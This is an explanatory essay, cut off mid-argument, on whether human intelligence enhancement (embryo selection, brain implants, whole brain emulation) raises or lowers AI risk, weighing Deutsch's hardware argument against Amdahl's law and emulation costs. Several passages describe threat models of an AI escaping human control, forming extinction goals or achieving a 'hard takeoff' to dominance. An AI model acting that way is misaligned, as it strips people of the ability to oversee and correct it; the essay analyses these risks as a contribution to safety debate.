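# Human enhancement, AI risk and the balance of power

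## What human enhancement is and how it bears on AI risk

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above what they would otherwise have been, rather than to treat an illness. The term covers strength, lifespan and mood as well as thinking, and much of the ethical debate is about doping in sport, cosmetic surgery and the choices parents make for their children. The enhancements that bear on artificial intelligence are those that might make people better at thinking: genetic selection and editing, drugs, brain implants and, in the most extreme case, running a copy of a brain on a computer.

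Some people who expect AI systems to escape human control hope that smarter people could work out how to make those systems safe. But smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner, or use their advantage over everyone else.

### Enhancement and therapy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard definition of an enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves the body or its functioning beyond what health requires. By this definition, whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is a treatment if the cyclist is injured and an enhancement if the cyclist is healthy. Developers of even exotic enhancements will therefore nearly always be able to cite some group of patients when they seek approval, and regulators may find it harder to control healthy people's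 use of an approved product than its development.

It is hard to say where restoring health ends and enhancement begins. One approach leaves the decision to the medical profession, but doctors have a long history of turning new problems into medical ones. Another compares the patient with what people of similar age and sex can normally do. This would class vaccines as enhancement, because they raise resistance to disease above the normal level, yet everyone regards them as medicine. A third requires a diagnosable disease, though new diagnoses are easy to invent. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, likewise found that appeals to nature, therapy and disease all fall short as limits.

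Some philosophers drop the distinction. A book review on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes a definition of enhancement as any biological or psychological change that raises a person's chances of a good life. The reviewer fairly objects that this includes nutrition, academic study and all good medicine. A vague distinction can still be useful, though. A 2009 commentary in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News illustrates this with the puzzle of the heap, in which heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say how many grains make one.

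A healthy, rested person who drinks coffee to concentrate is taking a drug with no illness to treat, so this is enhancement on the usual definition. It is less clear whether the same is true for someone who slept badly. But the effect is small and gone by evening, and the size of a gain matters far more to AI risk than whether it counts as enhancement.

A speech implant is harder to classify. Suppose a paralysed patient who cannot speak receives a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. The implant turns the patient's brain activity into words, which is plainly therapy. A software update then lets the patient produce text faster than a healthy typist. The implant is now an enhancement if the test is whether it takes the patient beyond normal functioning, but it is still therapy if the test is whether it treats a disease. The Stanford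 Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar puzzle about whether engineers should make powered wheelchairs stop at the distance where a walking person would tire. Hardly anyone thinks they should, and the patient should presumably keep the extra speed too. When a healthy person buys the same implant to write faster, it is an enhancement by both tests, and by then surgeons will have years of practice on patients.

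The third case is a chatbot that someone consults all day, and that may help them write programs or legal letters they could not write alone. The standard usage excludes electronic tools, but two writers who matter to this debate include them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge counted every improvement in access to information as a kind of increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that people could merge with machines through electrodes in the brain or by becoming "really close friends with a chatbot".

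From here on, enhancement means a change to the person, which excludes external tools such as chatbots. If chatbots counted, every better AI model would enhance its users by definition, and asking whether enhancement protects people from AI would amount to asking whether AI does. Ability borrowed from an AI system is also only as trustworthy as the system, and that trustworthiness is what is in doubt. External AI tools are still an important comparison, because a healthy adult has little reason to accept brain surgery for something that a screen and keyboard already provide. If an implant connects its owner to a chatbot, only the implant is a change to the person.

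### How much smarter

Human intelligence amplification (HIA) is enhancement of the ability to solve problems by thinking. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on it and publishes online as tsvibt, wrote two essays on whether it would raise or lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) makes the case that it would lower the risk, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects reasons to think it would raise it. He calls amplification "strong" when the gain is about 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to make an average person a genius, or a genius a world-class genius.

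An IQ test typically tests vocabulary, pattern-finding, short-term memory and speed. Its makers scale the results so that the average for an age group is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. An average person who gained 30 points would outscore about 98% of people, and one who gained 50 would reach a level found in about one person in 2,300. Because the scores only show how people rank against each other, a score of 150 doesn't mean that someone thinks 50% better than a person who scores 100.

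Benson-Tilsen's idea of intelligence is much wider than IQ. It includes judgement, creativity, wisdom, political charisma, empathy, and the capacity to keep attending to a question. He settles for IQ in practice because researchers can measure it fairly easily and will struggle to increase traits they cannot measure. He admits that raising only the measurable traits could be distorting. He also excludes kindness, conscientiousness and determination from his definition of intelligence. This matters a good deal for AI risk, because we cannot infer from a gain of 50 IQ points what the person will want to do with it.

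His earlier *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) used "strong" in a more extreme sense, to mean creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean. He puts that level at one person in a trillion, and a trillion is several times the number of people who have ever lived. It would correspond to an IQ of 205, which no test could verify, and a 50-point gain would only bring someone there from 155. Confusing the two meanings makes it easy to misread arguments about what "strong" amplification could achieve, so from here on the word refers to a gain of 30 to 50 points.

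### The routes

Embryo selection builds on ordinary fertility treatment. A clinic reads the DNA of several embryos and gives each a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Companies already sell this screening to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm directly, so that the child carries the change throughout the body and can pass it on. Benson-Tilsen thinks germline engineering is the approach that will work, though he warns that the estimates in the table at the start of his overview are "made-up numbers".

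Neither of these helps people already alive. Gene editing in adults would deliver the editing machinery to their brain cells. He expects this to have a much weaker effect than making the same changes at conception, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and many cells would never receive the edit. Drugs change the brain's chemistry temporarily, and he dismisses the existing "smart drugs" as too weak to matter. Brain-computer interfaces might one day add connections within a brain, between brains, or between a brain and a computer.

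Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer, where programmers could speed it up or alter it. It fits the definition of enhancement awkwardly, because the copy is enhanced rather than the original person, but it belongs on the list because the copy would start out as a human mind. It also belongs there because Benson-Tilsen warns that a half-successful emulation could be a major advance towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do.

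### What could go wrong, and who could lose power

Enhancement bears differently on different worries about advanced AI. One worry is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a well-known argument for this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Nicholas Agar, who disputes the argument in *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, summarises it as follows. AI research will produce a mind that can improve its own thinking, and repeated improvement will soon turn it into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. That system would have the power to drive humanity extinct and could form the goal of doing so. Agar accepts that the threat is not zero, but thinks it is rational to assume that people will solve the problem of control, and wrong to delay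 AI's benefits for fear of a very improbable disaster.

Much of the disagreement about enhancement and loss of control is over whether enhancement would speed up alignment research or capabilities research more. Smarter people might solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. But capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, is also intellectual work, so smarter people might speed it up too.

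Misuse occurs when an AI does what its user asks and the user intends harm, such as when someone asks for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A more intelligent population would include more capable attackers and more capable defenders. Benson-Tilsen argues that extra brainpower generally favours good outcomes because they take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do afterwards. This is a reasonable point about the average use of intelligence, but it is less reassuring where a single attacker can do enormous damage, since a defence may have to succeed every time.

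Concentration of power is the danger that a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check, even if the AI works exactly as that group wishes. Enhancement could increase this danger if the same people controlled both technologies. It could also reduce the danger if it enabled many more people to understand what the powerful were doing and organise against it.

Power can shift between people and AI, among people, and between states, all at once. The balance between people and AI depends on whether humans can still understand, correct and refuse the systems around them. Among people, the fear is of a hereditary upper class, which the ethics literature calls the "genobility", as opposed to the "genpoor". Between states, the advantage might go to a government that enhanced its scientists or soldiers first. According to Benson-Tilsen, such rivalry could add to AI risk well before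 any enhanced child grew up, because a government that saw a rival pursuing amplification and keeping it to itself might hurry to build AGI so as not to fall behind.

A programme that improved one of these balances could easily damage another. A few dozen brilliant alignment researchers might strengthen humanity's position against AI but also hold an alarming amount of power over everyone else. Benson-Tilsen's answer is wide access. He argues that a technology confined to a few may let them escape society's rules, while one that reaches everybody strengthens the majority that enforces those rules. His second essay assumes open access, partly because he thinks restricting it would be impractical and would cause justified conflict. His argument depends heavily on this assumption, which seems least likely to hold in the early years, when any such technology would be scarce and expensive.

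### How the debate developed

In 1993 Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He recommended more attention to what he called Intelligence Amplification as an alternative to pure AI, and thought it would probably be easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Most of his proposals were for better interfaces and networks, the external tools set aside above, although he also discussed implants. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path but reported that he had not. One of his reviewers said that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister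 elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with humanity's evolutionary history of deadly competition.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shifted the focus to AI and made enhancement secondary. Its second chapter, as the reading-group guide *SRG 4* outlines, covers other routes to superintelligence besides AI, namely better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces and well-organised networks. Bostrom considered machine intelligence the more likely route. He also discussed enhancement policy under the principle of differential technological development, which is to try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Enhancement is hard to classify under that principle because it could both prepare people for superintelligence and make superintelligence arrive sooner.

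Three years later Altman called a merger of people and machines "probably our best-case scenario", arguing that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. He has since entered the business with Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that The Debrief described as a direct rival to Elon Musk's Neuralink. His public language has softened, and The Nation (2026) contrasted his newer talk of tools to "augment and elevate people" with the 2017 essay.

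Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose shutting down frontier AI development first and then giving enhanced researchers years or decades to work on alignment, rather than pursuing a merger. Vinge had thought of amplification as another way to reach superhuman intelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a way to prepare for superintelligence.

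Enhancement's effect on the danger from AI depends on whether the two share technologies, whether enhancement arrives in time, and whom it helps. If the same chips and algorithms drive both, AI progress will also advance enhancement, and a halt to AI could hold enhancement back. Vinge wrote that his first three routes depended largely on computer hardware, and according to a comment in an annotated reprint of his essay, the biological route does too, indirectly. Enhancement may also be slow to take effect. A child born from a selected embryo needs about two decades to become a researcher, and Benson-Tilsen's second essay assumes a substantial probability of AGI within ten years and a substantial probability that it is many decades away. The gains could go to the people trying to make AI safe or to the people racing to build it, and to whole populations or to a few families and governments.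 Benson-Tilsen, who favours the technology, guesses that amplification would give an especially large direct boost to theoretical AI research, which he thinks brings AGI closer in the long run and would be the hardest work for regulators to detect.

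## Whether the hardware behind AI can also enhance people

David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks people need not fear that AI on ever faster chips will leave them behind, because any faster computer also gives people a way to think faster. If he is right, progress in AI hardware also brings human enhancement, so machines cannot stay ahead for long.

### Deutsch's argument

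He put the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, roughly as follows:

1. A human brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory.
2. So the only limits that a brain's hardware sets on its thinking are speed and memory.
3. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the technology in it, to make their own thinking just as fast. They can add memory in the same way.
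4. So AI has no lasting hardware advantage over people.

Deutsch is blunter in his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), where he calls the worry about AGIs on better hardware "a fallacy, since human thought will be accelerated by the same technology". He adds that people have had technological help with thinking since they invented writing and tallying.

Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean an artificial person who comes up with explanations, chooses its own goals and can refuse orders. He told the Dutch research organisation TNO that this is almost the opposite of existing AI, which has to be obedient (*David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, 2022). He expects AGIs to be dangerous in the way that people are, and his remedy is to give them full human rights and a place in an open society. That remedy assumes that citizens are roughly equal in ability. A citizen who thought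 a thousand times faster than everyone else would be hard to hold to the law, so the remedy depends heavily on whether the hardware argument works.

### What a universal brain can do

Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can run any program. Strictly, this requires unlimited memory, which neither a brain nor a computer has, but a patient person with enough paper can follow any program one step at a time. In that sense, Deutsch's starting point is sound.

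Deutsch's claim also means very little in practice. A good AI chip performs about a thousand trillion operations a second. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 300 million years to match one second of the chip's work. Deutsch accepts that people die and that some calculations would outlast the universe. He says that his claim holds "apart from speed and memory capacity", but those two exceptions cover nearly everything that worries people about fast machines.

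A second difficulty is that a person can follow a program without understanding it. Someone who worked through a translation program by hand could produce good Mandarin without knowing a word of it. Deutsch addresses understanding in a separate argument about software. He thinks every thinking being, natural or artificial, gains understanding by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, so people could reach any kind of explanation that an AGI could.

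The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees. He suspects that some aliens may grasp things that humans never will, just as apes will never grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that even if mathematical insight, or love, did need a special piece of brain, that piece would affect the rest of the brain only by sending electrical signals and altering the levels of chemicals. An artificial device that worked out the same signals and chemical changes would do the same job, so a person born without the piece could have the device fitted. This is a good argument that such abilities are within reach in principle, but it doesn't show that anyone can build the device or connect it.

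The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's distinction between a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it stands, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first building another kind of mind. Bostrom thinks different forms of superintelligence share the same indirect reach. One could say the same of people and AGIs, and Deutsch would then be right about indirect reach. But humanity could also extend its indirect reach by building a superintelligence, which is unlikely to reassure people who fear one.

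### What speed and memory leave out

Patel told Deutsch that he disagreed that people can "arbitrarily and easily" expand the brain's speed and memory. He then set the point aside, and they argued about whether differences in human intelligence come from hardware or software.

Kaj Sotala had made much the same objection a decade earlier in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), noting that a mind on a computer can move to better hardware, whereas humans cannot drastically upgrade their brains. Even a mind that runs only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. If digital researchers also design the next generation of chips and then run on them, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, until something like the time needed to build a factory limits the pace.

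Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a fuller list of digital advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. But brains do an enormous amount in parallel, and a single thought may take a computer a great many cycles, so a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, so a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across if any two parts are to exchange messages within a hundredth of a second. With the same time limit, a computer that uses light could be as big as a dwarf planet. People can also keep only four or five things in mind at once.

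Deutsch could file all of this under speed and memory. He would have more trouble with the rest of the list:

- **Copying.** A computer can produce any number of exact copies of a program, each as skilled as the original, while a baby starts out knowing nothing of what its parents learned.
- **Shared memory.** A billion copies of one program could pool their databases every hour, so that each knew what all the others had just found out. Bostrom notes that this needs a standard format for memories, which the first emulated brains would lack.
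- **Easy editing.** A programmer can change a setting, see what happens and change it back. Experiments of that sort on living brains are far harder.
- **Common goals.** Copies of one program could all want the same thing, which large groups of people hardly ever do.

A faster brain with a better memory would still have none of these. Deutsch points out that an AGI that makes a running copy of itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware, so copying is expensive. This is a good answer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that machines with backups would have no reason to fear punishment, but it does much less to reduce AI's advantage over people. Sotala estimates that a human takes nearly two to three decades to become able to do productive work, and that raising an American child to 18 costs more than $200,000. To copy a trained AI, its owner pays only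 for another machine to run it on.

### Using a computer and thinking with one

The third step in the argument is the weakest because it conflates two uses of a fast computer. People have used computers as tools for decades, but nobody has ever run their own thoughts on one.

Chess shows the difference between using a computer and thinking faster. Deutsch told TNO that a computer can consider billions of moves where a human player considers a few hundred. A player who can consult the computer will play superb chess with its help, but only by copying the moves it finds, and will still consider a few hundred moves. Deutsch's only examples, which are writing, tallying and spreadsheets, help people in the same way, by doing part of the work outside the head. His conclusion requires the thinking itself to speed up, and engineers would have to replace parts of the brain with faster ones or emulate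 the whole brain to achieve that.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea that people will merge with machines, has described how he expects this to happen. In 2001, the physicist Stephen Hawking urged people to keep up with machines through genetic engineering and direct links between brains and computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating, and gave scientists' growing understanding of the brain as one reason. In an interview with Fortune (2013), he said smartphones were already "brain extenders" and predicted that in the 2030s computers the size of blood cells would enter the brain and connect it to the cloud.

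Kurzweil repeated the main idea in an interview about his latest book, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He argues that human brains are a fixed size, so people don't get smarter, while the cloud keeps growing. Once the two are connected, people will think much more deeply, and every improvement in computing will improve them too. In this view, people and machines advance together instead of competing.

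Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of how much computing a dollar buys. He says it rose from 0.000007 calculations a second in 1939 to 135 billion, allowing for inflation. That is an increase of about 19 quadrillion times (he said 75 quadrillion, which doesn't fit his own figures), or a doubling roughly every 18 months for 81 years. But the graph covers only computers, not the brain or the connection between brain and cloud. If the cloud's computing power doubles ten times while the brain stays the same, the combined system will improve a great deal, but nearly all the improvement will be in the part that isn't human.

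### How much a slow brain holds back

Even a perfect connection would leave some of the work to the brain, which limits how much a faster computer can speed up the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researcher spends 20 of them choosing what to try and deciding whether to believe the results, and a computer spends the other 80 calculating. If the computer becomes ten times faster, the calculations take 8 days and the project takes 28. If it becomes a million times faster, the calculations take about seven seconds, but the project still takes 20 days.

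In general, let *s* be the share of the original time that the brain must still supply, and let a computer do the rest *n* times faster. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second part of the denominator approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*s*. With *s* = 0.2, the limit is a fivefold speed-up, however fast the chips are. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show why adding processors brings diminishing returns.

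With chips a thousand times faster, the researcher finishes almost five times sooner. An AI that could do the whole project on the same chips, without waiting for anyone, would finish a thousand times sooner, in under two and a half hours. The next generation of chips would speed up the AI again but would barely help the researcher. So people benefit from the hardware behind AI, as Deutsch says, but for any given task the benefit levels off.

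Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies the same reasoning to people who work with AI agents. In his model, a person has to specify whatever the agent cannot guess, then check the output and correct mistakes. He simulated tasks in which 30% of the decisions were new to the agent. Human effort was 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a much more capable one that caught most of its own errors, but with either agent a task twice as long took about twice as much human effort. Liang acknowledges that he built this result into his assumptions, so the simulations could hardly have come out otherwise. The result would not hold if an agent could learn as it worked. The model also doesn't apply to agents that pursue their own goals, so its limit on human supervisors need not apply to the agents that people who fear a loss of control have in mind.

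One way to raise the limit is to hand over more of the work. If the researcher lets the computer choose most of the experiments and *s* falls to 0.05, the limit rises to twenty times, but the researcher then decides less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker whose AI needs no help once a job is under way, and finds that the time the worker takes to set up each job still limits how much they can get done.

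People can also take on bigger problems instead of solving the same ones faster, a point Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson. A researcher with better chips might run ten thousand simulations where they once ran ten. Scientists have used faster computers this way, so 1/*s* understates what they gain. The third way is to improve the brain. If an enhancement let the researcher do 20 days of thinking in 10, the limit on the speedup would double to ten times. The gains from enhancement and faster chips therefore multiply, which is a reason to want enhancement that the usual comparison between brains and machines leaves out.

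AI systems have bottlenecks too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers split tasks among several AI agents and timed them. Amdahl's law set an upper bound on the speed-up, and the teams fell well short of it even on work that was easy to divide. Adding copies of an AI doesn't help when each step has to wait for the one before, but faster chips still do. Physical experiments slow down both humans and AI. Suppose a 100-day project spends 30 days on growing cells in a laboratory, 20 on human thought and 50 on calculation. With unlimited computing power, the human team needs 50 days and the AI needs 30, so the AI is less than twice as fast. AI's hardware advantage is largest in work that is all thinking, such as mathematics, software and much of AI research.

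### Deutsch's best reply

Deutsch could answer that no law of nature fixes *s*. He has already argued that an artificial part could do the job of any piece of brain. Surgeons could in principle replace the slow regions one by one, and the share of thinking that ran at the brain's old speed would fall towards zero. He claims that AI's advantage cannot last, but not that these replacements would be quick or easy.

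I find no flaw in this as a claim about what is physically possible, but Amdahl's law applies inside the brain as well.

If surgeons replaced nine-tenths of a healthy person's brain with parts that worked instantly, but every thought still had to pass through the remaining tenth, the person would think at most ten times faster. Most of that gain would come with the last few replacements, after many rounds of brain surgery.

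He also replies that speed matters less than understanding. When TNO's interviewer said that people process only about 50 bits of information a second, he thought the true figure was higher but agreed that it was far below a computer's. He said people manage because they try to understand a position instead of checking every option, and that no existing program could do that. He was speaking in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, so his remark is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. It is also an odd defence of this argument, because an AGI, by his own definition, would understand things as people do and would have the faster hardware as well.

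An AI's advantage over people need not be "lasting" to matter, because an AI could do a great deal even if its advantage ended after fifty years. Sotala describes a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI gathers advantages and becomes the dominant power before people have time to react. If that is possible, being able to catch up later would not help people much.

### Who gains from each advance

Technological advances differ a good deal in whether they improve people, machines or both, and in how soon they do so. Deutsch and Kurzweil both write as if technology were one thing that improves people and machines alike.

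| Advance | Gain for AI | Gain for people | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Large: systems run faster, and more copies run at once | Indirect: better tools and more computing power for biology, with no change to the brain | Almost none for AI or for tools; years for any treatment that results |
| Learning algorithms | Large: more ability from the same chips | Some: better decoding of brain signals and better predictions from DNA | Months for AI; people also need an implant or a treatment |
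| Gene sequencing | Small: training data for models of biology | Direct: embryo selection depends on it | Clinics can use it now, but the child needs about two decades to grow up |
| Genome and protein models | Modest: more skill in biology, little general ability | Possibly large: they may show which DNA changes matter and help design editing tools | Years of laboratory work and trials, plus two decades for a change made in an embryo |
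| Electrodes | Small: mostly recordings of brain activity | Direct: more signals into and out of the brain | Years of trials, then surgery on one patient at a time |

Chips and learning algorithms contribute the most to AI progress, but people benefit from them mainly by using them as tools. DNA sequencing and electrodes do much more for people than for AI, but their benefits are delayed by clinical trials, surgery and the years children take to grow up. An engineer can install a better chip in thousands of machines in an afternoon, and nobody is hurt if it fails. So even when an advance can improve both people and AI, it nearly always improves AI first.

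As the table shows, a government could support human enhancement while adding very little to the power of AI systems by funding better sequencing or safer electrodes, but not by funding general-purpose chips.

### AI as a research tool

The hardware behind AI may do more for enhancement by speeding up research than by being connected to anyone's brain. Implants that restore speech already depend on machine learning. A neural network trained on recordings of the patient trying to speak estimates the intended sounds from the firing of neurons near the electrodes. A language model then picks the most likely words. Better algorithms can therefore improve an existing implant without further surgery.

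The difficulty in genetics is knowing what a given change to DNA would do. Polygenic scores are based on correlations across many people, and neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a score can predict a trait well without anyone knowing which variant causes the effect. This matters little to parents choosing between embryos, but editing an embryo requires knowing which letter to change.

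Genome models address this problem. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 after training it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms. It can generate new sequences and estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome in June 2025 and published it in the journal Nature in January 2026. AlphaGenome processes up to a million letters at a time and predicts how changing one of them would alter gene activity. Neither model predicts intelligence, and many steps separate the activity of a gene in a cell from a child's ability to reason.

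Kurzweil is less cautious about such models. He told Science Friday that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for working out the shapes of proteins, had got 200 million of them "exactly correct". These shapes are predictions, and the program gives some of them low confidence scores. He also credits AI with helping Moderna settle on its covid vaccine in two days. Whatever AI contributed, the human trials still took most of 2020. Amdahl's law applies here too, since a faster computer could cut at most two days from the design stage.

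OpenAI has said that it wants to speed up brain-interface research. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that the company was investing in Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, and would work with it on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". OpenAI expects AI to accelerate the bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and expects the finished interfaces to rely on AI to work out what users intend from weak and noisy signals. Merge Labs raised $250 million in that round, and OpenAI reportedly put in the most, according to Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*. OpenAI's announcement describes an investor's hopes and gives no estimate of how much time AI would save.

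If Merge Labs comes to depend on OpenAI's best models, its products will always arrive after those models. Enhancement of this kind could help people live with existing AI systems, but it could not prepare them for the first dangerous one. Decoders and genome models, by contrast, are specialised programs that cannot plan a project or run a company. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop frontier AI and then enhance the researchers, would have to do without frontier models in the laboratory, but a ban on only general-purpose systems could still leave them the specialised ones.

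## Whether brain science produces enhanced humans or brain-like AI

Unlike faster chips, brain science might improve people before it improves AI, since most people who work on it want to understand or heal human beings. But someone who learned how the brain thinks could also use its methods in software that was otherwise nothing like a human. This is a particular problem for whole brain emulation, because researchers trying to copy a person into a computer would probably learn enough to build brain-like AI well before they could copy the person.

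### How an emulation would work

The usual starting point is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to imitate outward behaviour, but an emulation has to produce it by the same internal causes.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincing new entries, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

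The work has five steps:

1. **Record.** While the animal is alive, researchers measure how its neurons respond to signals. They need these measurements to set up the model and later to check it.
2. **Scan.** They preserve the dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can see the detail.
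3. **Reconstruct the wiring.** Software follows each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
4. **Assign each cell its behaviour.** The diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves open how each one responds, or how its connections change with experience. Researchers have to infer this from the cell's shape and chemistry, or from experiments on similar cells.
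5. **Simulate.** A computer updates every neuron thousands of times per simulated second. In a simple model, each neuron has a voltage that rises with incoming signals and leaks away between them, and the neuron fires when the voltage passes a threshold. The model also needs a body, real or virtual, and something to sense.

The second step destroys the brain, so the person being copied would have to be dead already or die in the process.

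Sandberg and Bostrom think researchers could do all this without understanding the brain as a whole. The researchers would need only a complete record of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, researchers could copy a brain before learning how its parts produce intelligence. Much of the later argument is about whether that order is realistic.

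### What researchers have mapped

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals. The largest is the adult fruit fly's. In mice, they have mapped one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The Allen Institute, which took part, says the project took seven years and that the cubic millimetre contains around four kilometres of nerve fibre.

| | Neurons | Connections (synapses) | Neurons in a human brain, by comparison |
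|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fruit-fly brain | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 600,000 times as many |
| Mapped piece of mouse cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million | 700,000 times as many |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 170 trillion | |

Researchers have also scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, but people have fully checked only 104 of the neurons.

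Correcting the software's tracing of neurons has been the main expense in brain mapping. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. According to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, experts spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

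AI is now removing this obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software makes so few errors that checking its work costs no more than photography. The full cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm diagram to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion. The 2026 essay is more optimistic and suggests that the gel method, with faster microscopes, could scan a human brain for about $4 billion. That would take about 16,000 microscopes running for a year, and nobody has yet combined the gel with microscopes that fast.

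Even with a perfect wiring diagram, step 4 would remain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. The best model reproduces its basic movements but cannot learn. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

The main gap in researchers' knowledge is the rules for learning. They know well how a neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds, but much less about how its connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and weeks. They would need to watch the same connection for days in a living brain, but the only methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in the learning rules could matter a great deal. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines alter brain chemistry only slightly but impair memory, so an emulation with slightly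 wrong rules might talk sensibly at first and then gradually become a different person.

### An enhanced person who is also software

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that emulation may be "a radical new form of human enhancement". A successful emulation would begin with a particular person's memories, skills and values, but its owner could copy it, speed it up or edit it like any other digital mind. Copying may have the largest economic effect. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that employers would copy the best workers until wages fell close to the cost of running a copy.

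That cost would be high at first. The 2026 essay estimates that one emulation would need around 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips just to hold the state of all its connections in memory. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour.

The first emulations also could not think very fast. The computer has to update the neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one update before any of them starts the next. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds, but the neuron calculations alone take about 11. The essay therefore puts the limit at about five times human speed. At that speed, an hour's worth of thought would cost $8,000, compared with roughly $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. These figures depend on mid-2020s hardware and on guesses about how much biological detail matters, so the cost could fall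 a long way.

Edits to an emulation would be easy to undo but hard to get right. If small chemical changes affect personality, a change large enough to make someone much smarter could easily affect what they care about too.

### The coupling argument

If emulations arrived before AGI, they could give humanity very able helpers with human values. Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon argued that this order would improve the odds of a good outcome, as IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI* reports. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took that case seriously but warned that someone who funds emulation may get something else. He called two technologies coupled when developing one tends to bring the other with it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

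1. To emulate a brain, researchers must learn a great deal about how its parts work.
2. They will learn some of this long before they can emulate a whole person.
3. AI developers can use partial knowledge immediately, by combining a few of the brain's methods with ordinary software.
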